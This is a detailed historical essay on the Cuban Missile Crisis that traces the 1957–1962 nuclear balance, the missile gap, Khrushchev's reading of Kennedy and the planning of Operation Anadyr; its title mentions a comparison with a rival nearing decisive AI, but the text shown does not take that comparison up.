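# The Cuban Missile Crisis as a Confrontation over a Sudden Shift in the Nuclear Balance, and the Comparison with a Rival Nearing Decisive AI

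## The nuclear balance before Cuba, 1957 to 1961

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had secretly begun installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, ninety miles from the American coast. President John F. Kennedy demanded that he remove them, imposed a naval blockade and readied forces to attack the island. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately let Khrushchev know that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. Historians generally regard the crisis as the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war.

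The nuclear balance is the starting point for explaining why the missiles in Cuba mattered. It means how the United States and the Soviet Union compared in their ability to strike each other's homeland with nuclear weapons, including after absorbing an attack. By the end of 1961 the United States was far ahead. For the previous four years, many Americans had believed that the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be, and Khrushchev had done what he could to encourage that belief.

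### Weapons, bases and warning time

A country could deliver a nuclear weapon to another continent by long-range bomber, by a missile launched from a submarine near the enemy's coast, or by intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) gives the range of an ICBM as roughly 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles. Medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs) of the period could fly 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, and the intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) that Soviet engineers were then testing could fly about 2,000. MRBMs and IRBMs could devastate Europe from Soviet soil, but they needed a base closer to the American mainland to reach it.

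The nuclear balance depends on whether weapons would survive an attack, as well as on their number and range. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, later insisted on this narrow sense in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, defining first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the victim's "retaliatory second-strike forces", not merely to shoot first. Second-strike capability is the ability to survive such an attack and still retaliate. A country that has it can deter attack even if its enemy owns more weapons, because attacking would be suicidal.

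Early missiles were poor second-strike weapons. The first ICBMs were large and inaccurate and stood above ground, which left them "highly vulnerable" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2009); only later generations went into hardened silos. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reports that Soviet crews also needed several hours to fuel their missiles. Bombers were vulnerable too, but they could escape with warning. For much of the Cold War, the United States kept about 30 percent of its bombers ready to be airborne within about fifteen minutes. The Soviet air force kept none on alert and counted on having time to disperse them.

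A fifteen-minute margin that is comfortable against a bomber is thin against a missile. A missile launched from nearby shortens the warning further and may arrive from a direction the defender's radars do not cover. Moving missiles closer to their target can therefore change the balance even if the total number stays the same. An unprotected missile near the enemy would probably not survive an attack, so it is most useful to an owner who fires first.

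### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, and the United States had nothing comparable in service. On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev went further, declaring that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts at first accepted the claim as fact, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

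The rocket behind the boasts was the R-7, known to American analysts as the SS-6, which worked well as a space launcher but poorly as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, burned super-cooled fuel that crews could not store in it for long, and needed an enormous amount of ground equipment. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Khrushchev admitting years later that the R-7 had been "only a symbolic counterthreat".

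Washington knew nothing of that decision. Its analysts could track test flights but could not find launch sites outside the test range, so they estimated what Soviet factories might produce. In one crucial estimate, the low figure assumed the output of one plant and the high figure the output of two. Each service also tended to make estimates that supported its own budget. In August 1960 the Air Force, whose budget stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, predicted 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy predicted 50, and the CIA predicted 150.

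Some evidence did point the other way. Soviet engineers were testing missiles more slowly than expected. They had made 25 test flights by August 1959, while an expert panel had forecast 30 to 40. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find a trace of them. Air Force officers answered, correctly, that the United States had not looked everywhere. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down. To refute the Air Force, the CIA had to show that the missiles were not in the areas it had not photographed.

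The "missile gap" became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election, and Kennedy was among those pressing it. There is still some dispute over whether he believed in it. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the popular story that officials kept Kennedy in the dark until he took office. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, hold that his team came in with the "genuine belief" that the country might soon fall behind. These accounts can be reconciled, because the CIA's own prediction was so inflated that even a well-briefed candidate could have worried.

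### How the gap closed

In August 1960 the first fully successful CORONA reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, analysts ruled out most of the suspected missile sites on their list. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone would not have been enough to prove this, but the photographs increasingly supported it.

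On 21 September 1961 the intelligence agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. They now put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The table compares the agencies' forecasts with launcher counts from later analysis, as reproduced by Bird and Bird.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' estimate, February 1960 | Air Force figure, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, September 1961 | Actual number |
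|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The new estimate was still too high for 1961, though its forecast for 1963 proved right. The Air Force dissented again, putting the number at about 50. The count of four covers the launch pads near Plesetsk, in northern Russia; Air Power Australia's *RVSN Analysis* counts six by including two test pads at Baikonur.

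Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, later told the broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". He probably dated the conclusion about missiles too early, since most of the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers that June. But he was right about the overall balance, because the American lead in bombers was already overwhelming.

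### The Gilpatric speech

The Kennedy administration chose to publicize this discovery because of Berlin. The United States, Britain and France held the western half of the city, deep inside communist East Germany, and Khrushchev wanted them out. In late 1958 he had given them six months to accept a German settlement on his terms. This was an attempt at compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent do or undo something rather than to deter it from acting. NATO stood firm and the deadline passed. In August 1961 the East Germans, with Khrushchev's permission, closed the border inside Berlin and began to build the Wall. Kennedy accepted this fait accompli, a gain made quickly and presented as finished so that the other side must either accept it or escalate to undo it.

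Khrushchev was still pressing over Berlin that autumn, and officials feared what he might try if he thought Americans still believed his missile claims. Kahan and Long cite the administration's conclusion that his false confidence could bring the world close to war. On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric spoke to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy read the text beforehand, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy drafted parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. Gilpatric recalled these details in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), an interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He said the speech was also meant for the NATO allies, whom Washington was urging to spend more on conventional forces.

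He was blunt in the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refueling in the air. After a surprise attack, its forces could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit by striking first. He said Soviet threats had to be weighed against "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority".

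Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defense minister, replied two days later at the Communist Party congress then under way in Moscow. "The threat does not frighten us!" he said (quoted in Weapons and Warfare), and he accused the United States of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". He also told the congress that Soviet scientists had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight. CIA analysts found this claim ambiguous because he did not explain how they had done it (CIA 1961).

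Part of this was bluster, but the fear behind it had a basis. If the Americans could count the Soviet missiles, they could also locate them, and a handful of unprotected launch pads was an easy target. According to Kahan and Long, Soviet leaders began to suspect that Washington was moving toward a first-strike doctrine, or at least acquiring the means to threaten their deterrent. Such a strike is preventive if it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An American strike on the four Plesetsk launchers in 1961 would have been preventive if ordered because there would be dozens within two years, but pre-emptive if ordered because crews were fueling the missiles for launch.

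### The forces at the end of 1961

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6,874 active American strategic warheads for 1961: 6,730 for bombers, 84 on submarines and 60 on ICBMs. Norris and Cochran count 449 Soviet warheads at the end of that year, with 57 on submarines and nearly all the rest for a force of 133 bombers. The United States therefore had about fifteen times as many. The Soviet figure is less certain than the American one because it rests largely on American intelligence estimates. Neither total shows how many warheads each side could have launched immediately, but the gap was probably wider by that measure because Soviet bombers did not stand alert.

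Washington had been wrong about Soviet ICBMs but was much closer to the truth about shorter-range missiles. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 operational MRBM launchers, most of them in the west of the country and aimed at Europe. The satellite photographs made them more confident of that figure. Khrushchev had plenty of working missiles, but almost none of them could reach the United States.

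Despite American superiority, analysts judged in the same estimate that the few Soviet ICBMs posed "a grave threat to a number of US urban areas", though they could do little against American nuclear forces. An American first strike would have had to destroy nearly every Soviet bomber, submarine and missile to spare those cities. Soviet planners, however, could not be sure that enough of these weapons would survive for them to retaliate. The value of a fifteen-to-one lead under these conditions became one of the central disputes about the crisis.

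The American lead was also growing. Kennedy had tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a solid-fueled ICBM that crews could keep ready to fire at all times. He kept both programs after the missile gap had vanished. McNamara called them a hedge, because the Soviet Union had the factories to build a large force later. By Gilpatric's account, the Air Force first asked for several thousand Minutemen, came down to 2,000, and was unhappy when the administration settled on 1,000.

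### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

These totals exclude the intermediate-range missiles that the United States had promised its allies after Sputnik. European governments had begun to doubt that Washington would defend them once Soviet rockets could reach American cities, so President Dwight Eisenhower's administration offered to base missiles on their soil as reassurance. Morgan gives the numbers as 60 Thor missiles for Britain, 30 Jupiters for Italy and 15 Jupiters for Turkey. The Jupiters were already obsolete, and the 15 in Turkey added little military strength to an arsenal of several thousand warheads. But they were close to Soviet territory, and because they were vulnerable to attack, they made most sense as first-strike weapons.

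American officials knew the weakness of the Turkish missiles. Before Kennedy met Khrushchev at Vienna in June 1961, they had discussed replacing them with a Polaris submarine in the eastern Mediterranean. Khrushchev took such a hard line at the summit that Kennedy's advisers thought withdrawal "might seem a sign of weakness". Kennedy let construction go on, and the first Turkish site became operational in March 1962.

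Khrushchev saw the Jupiters above all as an insult. At Vienna he complained about hostile missiles on Soviet borders, and he often returned to the subject with colleagues. He drew an analogy from this grievance, reasoning that if he had to live with American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy would have to live with Soviet missiles in Cuba. Morgan considers the analogy understandable but false, because it ignored Kennedy's fear of appearing weak, which had also kept the Jupiters in Turkey.

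## What Khrushchev concluded about Kennedy, April 1961 to early 1962

In comparing Cuba to Turkey, Khrushchev assumed that Kennedy would put up with the missiles. A popular explanation is that he thought Kennedy was weak. On this view, Kennedy abandoned the exiles who landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, let Khrushchev bully him at Vienna in June, and stood by in August while the Berlin Wall went up. The Atlantic Council has published a version of this argument, in which Kennedy left Vienna afraid that Khrushchev thought him indecisive, and the missile crisis confirmed that fear.

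Most of Khrushchev's recorded contemptuous remarks about Kennedy concern Kennedy's weak control over his own government rather than his nerve. Khrushchev thought that a president with so little control might end up in a war.

### The Bay of Pigs

Kennedy inherited from Eisenhower a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro, who had taken power in Cuba in 1959 and turned to Moscow for support. About 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April 1961. Within three days Castro's forces had won what he called "total victory", as Keesing's reported in *Abortive Invasion Attempt by Anti-Castro Exiles* (1961).

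Kennedy had ruled out a rescue well in advance. On 9 February Admiral Robert Dennison, the commander of the Atlantic Fleet, asked him whether the Navy should prepare to rescue the exiles. According to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation, Kennedy answered "definitely no" and said that if the landing failed, the men would fade into the hinterland. He kept to this decision almost completely. He cancelled a second air strike by the exiles' bombers, and at the end he allowed only one hour of cover by unmarked Navy jets, which failed to meet the planes they were meant to protect.

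During the fighting, Khrushchev threatened to help Cuba repel the attack and hinted at trouble for American interests elsewhere. Kennedy replied that the United States "intends no military intervention in Cuba", according to a State Department note on the exchange. Khrushchev wrote back on 22 April, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, that Washington had plainly prepared and paid for the invasion and carried the "gangs of mercenaries" to the beach.

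Khrushchev could have concluded from the episode that Kennedy lacked the resolve to finish what he started or, just as plausibly, that Kennedy wanted Castro gone and might return with a larger force. In the letter, at least, he treated Kennedy as an aggressor caught in a lie. He had a propaganda reason to do so, but fear of another invasion recurs in Soviet documents over the next eighteen months, including private ones.

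### The Vienna summit

Kennedy went to Vienna believing that Khrushchev doubted America would ever risk nuclear war for its vital interests. Two of his closest advisers recalled that he was already convinced of this when he took office. When the idea of a meeting first came up, he said privately that he had to show Khrushchev "we can be just as tough as he is". These recollections appear in an American government history of the early summits, now at the Reagan Library. George Kennan, the ambassador to Yugoslavia and a leading Soviet specialist, told the State Department that he disagreed, because he thought Khrushchev already knew that the United States would respond to a challenge.

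The two men met on 3 and 4 June 1961. Kennedy, in severe pain from a back injury, spent much of the first day warning against "miscalculation". Khrushchev said, in effect, that he was sick of the word. He complained that Americans wanted the Soviet Union to "sit like a schoolboy with its hands on the desk". Kennedy then admitted to a "misjudgment" over Cuba and said that American policy in Laos, where a civil war was under way, had not always been wise, but Khrushchev admitted no mistakes in return.

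Kennedy also conceded to Khrushchev that his administration regarded the forces of the communist bloc and those of the West as "more or less in balance". He may have meant this as reassurance, or as an argument for leaving things as they were. By August Khrushchev was telling Amintore Fanfani, the Italian prime minister, that Kennedy himself had acknowledged an "equality of forces", which Khrushchev took to mean equal numbers of nuclear weapons. The United States had about fifteen times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. In a speech that October, Gilpatric publicly withdrew whatever Kennedy had conceded.

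Kennedy gave up nothing on Berlin, the subject Khrushchev cared about most. Khrushchev said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which in his view would end Western rights of access to the city. Kennedy replied that American troops had fought their way to Berlin, and that nobody would trust American commitments if they let themselves be expelled. After lunch on the second day, Kennedy asked for a last private talk. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev offered a six-month interim agreement, after which Western forces would have to leave; otherwise he would sign the treaty in December. He softened these terms slightly by suggesting that token Western contingents could stay alongside Soviet ones. But he said that his decision was "firm and irrevocable" and that he would meet force with force, and Kennedy ended the talk by saying it would be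 a cold winter.

The best-known evidence that Khrushchev thought Kennedy weak comes from Kennedy himself. Right after the last session, he told James Reston of the New York Times that it had been the "roughest thing in my life". He supposed that Khrushchev had concluded from the Bay of Pigs that he was inexperienced and "had no guts". This is good evidence of how Kennedy felt, but he was guessing at Khrushchev's thinking, and his guess matched what he had believed before he left Washington. One of his aides later claimed that even the gloom was partly for show. By this account, Kennedy planned to give Reston "a grim picture" so that Americans would grasp how serious things were, but privately agreed with Charles de Gaulle, the French president, that Khrushchev was bluffing.

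Other Americans came home with the opposite impression. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow who had been at the talks, told colleagues on 7 June that he thought Khrushchev had been impressed with Kennedy's general ability. A State Department collection includes the minutes of that meeting and of Kennedy's briefing for congressional leaders on 6 June. Kennedy told the leaders that Khrushchev had wanted "to know whether we would fight". He read to them at length from the record of the talks, but skipped his own remarks about Cuba.

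Soviet evidence from the same weeks is thinner. On 17 June the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a secret decree on the talks, which the CIA obtained and translated as *Decree of the Central Committee of the CPSU Concerning the Vienna Talks* (1961). The committee praised Khrushchev's "aggressive spirit" and warned that there should be "no illusions" about Kennedy's stand, since early agreement was unlikely. Nothing in the decree suggests that Kennedy was ready to give in. But it was written for thousands of officials, so Khrushchev probably would not have put his private opinion of Kennedy in it.

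The evidence for Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy consists mainly of recollections, and they conflict. Fyodor Burlatsky, who wrote speeches for Khrushchev, recalled decades later that Khrushchev had thought Kennedy too young and too intellectual to make decisions in a crisis. In his memoirs, Khrushchev described Kennedy as well-informed and reasonable, and said he felt rather sorry for him at the end of their Vienna summit. But he dictated the memoirs after the missile crisis and Kennedy's assassination, when he had good reason to present his opponent as a worthy partner.

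### Berlin, from July to October 1961

Kennedy answered the December deadline with a televised speech on 25 July, asking for more than $3 billion in extra military spending, a larger army and the power to call up reserves. Khrushchev was then at his Black Sea villa with John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. In the Soviet record of their talk on the morning of 27 July, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev said that Kennedy had "sort of tentatively declared war on us". He warned that if this young and energetic man wanted to show his energy by starting a war, he would be the last president of the United States. McCloy, who said he had not read the speech, replied that Kennedy would fight over American rights in Berlin but did not intend to fight over a treaty.

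A week later Khrushchev gave the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, a much fuller assessment. The surviving notes, *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries* (1961), contain the strongest contemporary support for the "weak president" reading. Khrushchev said that the adversary had "proved to be less staunch" than expected, and that Kennedy had tried to frighten them and then "got scared himself". The translator gives the Russian word translated as "staunch", *zhestokii*, which ordinarily means harsh or cruel. Khrushchev may therefore have meant that the Americans were less fierce than he had feared, rather than that they were irresolute. He was also trying to talk nervous allies into a risky policy, so he had reason to play down the danger.

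Later in the speech he called Kennedy "too much of a light-weight", meaning that Kennedy had too little influence with either American party to control so large and powerful a state. He compared him with John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who used to go to the brink of war and then step back. Khrushchev said Dulles could do this because nobody doubted his courage, but Kennedy "will be called a coward" if he tries it. He added that Kennedy had told a Soviet visitor that his senators would arrest him if he accepted the Soviet proposals. Khrushchev called the United States a "barely governed state" and concluded that war was "also possible".

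This fairly sophisticated argument is a reason not to pressure Kennedy recklessly, because a president whose own side suspects him of weakness has less room to give way than a well-known hard-liner does.

Khrushchev was already preparing a move that would not require Kennedy to give way. People were leaving East Germany through the open border in Berlin. A catalogue entry in the University of Maryland Digital Archive describes a conversation on 1 August in which Khrushchev and the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, discussed closing it. Ulbricht's police and troops closed the border on the night of 12 to 13 August. Kennedy sent 1,500 more soldiers to West Berlin and did nothing to the Wall.

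Kennedy's inaction over the Berlin Wall was consistent with what he had said. He had promised to defend West Berlin, its Western garrison and the routes to it, and the Wall threatened none of these. On the flight from Vienna he had remarked that it would be stupid to risk a million American lives over access rights on a motorway, and that the freedom of all Western Europe would have to be at stake before he took that risk. Khrushchev could reasonably have concluded that Kennedy would fight for a declared commitment and tolerate a sudden change on the communist side of the line, though this left open whether missiles in Cuba would count as such a change.

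On 17 October, at the party congress in Moscow, Khrushchev dropped his December deadline, announcing that he would no longer insist on signing a treaty by the end of the year. Gilpatric's speech cannot explain the retreat, because it came four days later. Kennedy's build-up probably contributed, and the Wall had already removed the most urgent reason for a treaty. Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, later wrote that Khrushchev had come to Vienna to dictate and was soon backing down. If Khrushchev had really concluded that Kennedy would not fight, he would have had little reason to drop the deadline.

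Ten days later American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing between the American and Soviet sectors of Berlin. East German guards had begun to demand papers from American officials in civilian clothes. Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, sent soldiers to escort the officials through and then brought up tanks to back them. Soviet tanks arrived on 27 October and stopped about a hundred yards from the American tanks. After about sixteen hours the Soviet tanks pulled back a short distance, and the Americans followed.

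Each side could describe the withdrawal to its own advantage. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, said he had used Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, to ask for the Soviet tanks to leave. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that he had withdrawn first because the Americans were stuck and needed a way out. President Kennedy had shown that he would deploy tanks over a minor right of access, and that he would settle quietly through a private channel if he could avoid appearing to retreat. Khrushchev may have been more interested in this willingness to settle.

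### Operation Mongoose and the threat to Cuba

American pressure on Cuba grew as the Berlin crisis eased. On 30 November 1961 Kennedy authorized Operation Mongoose, a covert program to help Cubans overthrow Castro. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general known for counterinsurgency work in the Philippines, ran it, and Robert Kennedy pressed for progress. The CIA infiltrated agents and organized sabotage from Florida. In February 1962 Lansdale drew up a timetable aiming for an open revolt in October. American planners accepted that the revolt might need American troops to succeed, though Kennedy never committed to sending them.

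Khrushchev probably did not know the program's name or timetable, but he and Castro knew about the raids. He also received a first-hand account of Kennedy's feelings about Cuba from his son-in-law, Aleksei Adzhubei, editor of the newspaper Izvestia, who had breakfast with the president on 30 January 1962. In *Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington to the CC CPSU* (1962), dated 12 March, he reported that Kennedy raised Cuba almost at once.

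Kennedy denied that he was planning an invasion. But when Adzhubei brought up the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy struck the table with his fist and said he had told Allen Dulles, then the CIA director, to "learn from the Russians". The Russians, he said, had ended the trouble in Hungary in three days, referring to the 1956 uprising that Soviet tanks had crushed. Castro later told the French journalist Jean Daniel that the report of this conversation had helped convince him an invasion was coming.

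Khrushchev's fear of an invasion is hard to reconcile with the claim that he thought Kennedy timid, because a timid man would not invade. He could have held both views only if he thought that others might push Kennedy into invading, which is roughly what he had told the Warsaw Pact leaders. In September 1962, in a letter to Kennedy quoted in a State Department note, he was still complaining that the United States claimed a right to attack Cuba "whenever it wishes". The missiles were already on their way by then, so the letter was partly cover for the deployment.

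Adzhubei also reported much about American politics to Moscow. Kennedy had won narrowly in 1960 and was anxious about the congressional elections of November 1962. The journalist Marquis Childs told Adzhubei that keeping some 125,000 reservists in uniform was losing Kennedy about half a million votes, counting those of wives and parents. A careful reader in Moscow should have seen this as a sign of resolve, since Kennedy was continuing the Berlin build-up despite the political damage at home.

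Adzhubei dwelt more on the difference between Kennedy's public and private manner. For a second meeting, Kennedy had a car drive Adzhubei around Washington to shake off reporters and bring him in by a private entrance. Kennedy then said that he opposed German reunification but had to support it in public, and that it was "impossible for us to leave West Berlin". He said earnestly that Americans found it very hard "from a psychological point of view" to accept what was happening in Cuba, so close to their coast. Adzhubei answered that they would have to get used to a great many new things.

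### Resolve, domestic pressure or concealment

Khrushchev was wrong about how Kennedy would react to the missiles, and he could have made any of three mistakes. He may have underrated Kennedy's willingness to run risks. He may have understood that willingness but misjudged what American politics would let Kennedy accept. Or he may have expected to finish installing the missiles before Kennedy found out.

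The case that Khrushchev misjudged Kennedy's resolve rests on Kennedy's remarks to Reston, later memories such as Burlatsky's and a few lines of the August speech. Another remark often cited is Khrushchev's comment to Stewart Udall, the American interior secretary, in September 1962 that Kennedy lacked courage over Berlin. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962* makes clear that he meant the courage to settle the question the way Khrushchev wanted. He was complaining that Kennedy would not defy his own hard-liners. Khrushchev also abandoned his deadline, withdrew his tanks and feared for Cuba, all of which count against the case.

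Research on reputation gives some further reason for doubt, although scholars disagree. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders tend to explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances rather than its character, so a state that backs down seldom gets a reputation for weakness among its enemies. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders in a crisis judge threats mainly by the power and interests at stake. In one of his cases, with the roles reversed, American officials kept taking Khrushchev's threats over Berlin seriously even after he had let his deadlines lapse.

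Later work has revived the older view. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that states that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) argues that leaders acquire personal reputations, and that those who talk firmly and then fail to act suffer badly for it. If she is right, the Bay of Pigs, in Kennedy's third month in office, was especially bad for his reputation.

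A pattern across many disputes cannot establish what Khrushchev thought, but his recorded reasoning looks more like what Mercer and Press describe. He attributed Kennedy's behavior to the senators and to Kennedy's thin majority, and he gave great weight to the supposed equality of forces.

The documents from these months best support the view that Khrushchev misjudged the domestic pressure on Kennedy. He knew the pressure existed, and had even explained to his allies why it made Kennedy dangerous to corner. But he seems to have missed how it would apply to Cuba, where Kennedy had already been humiliated and where voters cared most. He had some grounds for thinking that Kennedy could privately live with things he had to condemn in public, since Adzhubei's report was full of examples. He may then have supposed that Kennedy would also quietly accept missiles in Cuba, provided he learned of them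 after the November elections. This is an inference, since no document from early 1962 spells out the reasoning, but it fits more of the evidence than the explanation that Khrushchev thought Kennedy lacked courage.

It also made everything depend on secrecy. According to Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, as reviewed in Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev hoped that palm trees would hide the missiles from American aircraft. He was wrong about how well the trees would conceal them, but that was not a misjudgment of Kennedy. His reliance on secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the "weak president" story, because he would have had much less need to deceive a president he expected to do nothing.

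## Khrushchev's plan to reveal finished missiles, May to mid-October 1962

Khrushchev chose secrecy at the start, before anyone had checked whether it was possible. On 21 May 1962 he proposed the missile plan to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. An aide's notes, *Presidium Protocol 32* (CPSU Presidium, 1962), record the proposal in only a few phrases. Khrushchev wanted a defense treaty with Castro and nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command, and he said to "carry this out secretly" and "then declare it."

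### The decision

The idea was probably a few weeks old by then. According to Garthoff (1988), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev had raised it with Anastas Mikoyan, his first deputy, in late April or early May, though Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that it came to him on a visit to Bulgaria in mid-May. Garthoff worked on the crisis at the State Department and later talked to Soviet participants. One of them, Burlatsky, traced the idea to a holiday in the Crimea, where Malinovsky pointed across the Black Sea and remarked on the American missiles in Turkey.

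Mikoyan objected that Castro would never accept the risk and that the Americans would find the missiles before they were ready. Khrushchev proposed to settle both points by sending Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the new commander of the Soviet missile forces, to ask Castro and inspect the terrain. This account comes from Mikoyan's son Sergo, who used his father's unpublished memoirs, so it may flatter Mikoyan. A HistoryNet review of Plokhy's book says Mikoyan also warned that American aircraft would bomb the launchers and kill Soviet soldiers, leaving Moscow to decide what to do next. Khrushchev finally told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore."

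The Presidium met again on 24 May and adopted the plan, as the CPSU Presidium's *Presidium Protocol No. 32 (continued)* (1962) confirms in two lines. Two days later, before anyone had asked Castro, the General Staff already had a list of the generals and admirals working on the plan, Operation "Anadyr" (Ivanov and Ivanov, 1962).

Biryuzov flew to Cuba at the end of May, using a delegation of agricultural experts as cover. Castro agreed to take the missiles to strengthen the socialist camp, and Biryuzov reported that the army could install them in secret. The Presidium gave its final approval on 10 June. Mikoyan had wrongly expected Castro to refuse, but he was right to doubt that the missiles could be hidden.

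### Why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba

The discussion on 21 May began with the question of how to help Cuba "so that it can remain firm". Khrushchev gave much the same reason on 30 October, two days after he agreed to remove the missiles. "Our main aim was to save Cuba," he told Antonin Novotny, the Czechoslovak leader, according to the *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). He added that the missiles in Cuba had little military importance because the Soviet Union could hit the United States from elsewhere.

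Khrushchev had good reason to tell the story this way. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba was the only public gain he could point to, and it counted as a victory only if saving Cuba had been the goal. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) points out that he also misled Novotny about the settlement by claiming to have dropped his demand over the missiles in Turkey. His boast about striking from elsewhere rested on only a few dozen ICBM launchers. But he did not invent his concern for Cuba afterwards, since it appears in the private notes from May, before he had anything to excuse.

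This explanation does not account for the weapons he chose. A Soviet garrison and a public treaty would have turned any invasion of Cuba into a war with the Soviet Union, much as the small Western garrison in West Berlin would have turned an attack on the city into a war with the West. Deterring an invasion hardly required IRBMs that could reach most of the continental United States. Malinovsky and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, put the Soviet Union first in their orders to the Soviet commander on the island, which described the missile forces as "the backbone for the defense of the Soviet Union and Cuba" (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*).

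The nuclear balance explains the choice better. Many Soviet officials privately conceded to Garthoff that the main purpose was to make up for the shortage of ICBMs. *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, a CIA staff study using information available through 1963, had reached the same conclusion. Moving some of the Soviet Union's many shorter-range missiles to Cuba was much quicker than building ICBMs at home. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba. On 21 May he had told the Presidium that this would be "an offensive policy", which suggests that protecting Cuba was not his only aim.

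The evidence for the other two motives is weaker. The CIA analysts thought that Khrushchev hoped to use the missiles to force a settlement over Berlin, but Berlin does not come up in the May notes on Cuba. He told Novotny that he had talked about Berlin that autumn to distract the Americans from Cuba, though he was unlikely to admit it if he had tried and failed to gain something there. In Bulgaria, just before he went to the Presidium, he had complained loudly about the Jupiters. The Jupiters help explain why he thought the deployment was fair, but not why he thought it was worth the risk.

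Khrushchev most likely wanted to act in Cuba because he feared for it, and chose missiles because of the nuclear balance. He never had to rank protecting Cuba against improving the nuclear balance, because the same missiles served both aims.

### Operation Anadyr

The planners named the operation after a river in far northeastern Siberia. They kept the destination from their own units, and Heitchue (2022) notes that some troops received winter clothing. The plan called for three regiments of R-12 MRBMs and two of R-14 IRBMs. Surface-to-air missiles, fighters, coastal defenses and four motorized rifle regiments would protect the ballistic missiles.

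The force also included tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against an invading army or fleet. The original plan provided 80 warheads for FKR cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, and one FKR regiment had orders to prepare to strike the American naval base at Guantánamo. On 7 September, three days after Kennedy publicly warned against offensive missiles in Cuba, Khrushchev added 12 nuclear-armed Luna rockets and six nuclear bombs for Il-28 aircraft, but rejected the defense ministry's request for 18 longer-range R-11 missiles. These details come from the National Security Archive (2013). *Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same total of 158 warheads for the whole force.

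| Weapon | Launchers planned | Nuclear warheads shipped to Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 24 | 36 |
| R-14 intermediate-range missile | 16 | 24 |
| FKR cruise missile | 16 | 80 |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | 12 |
| Il-28 bomber | (a squadron of aircraft) | 6 |

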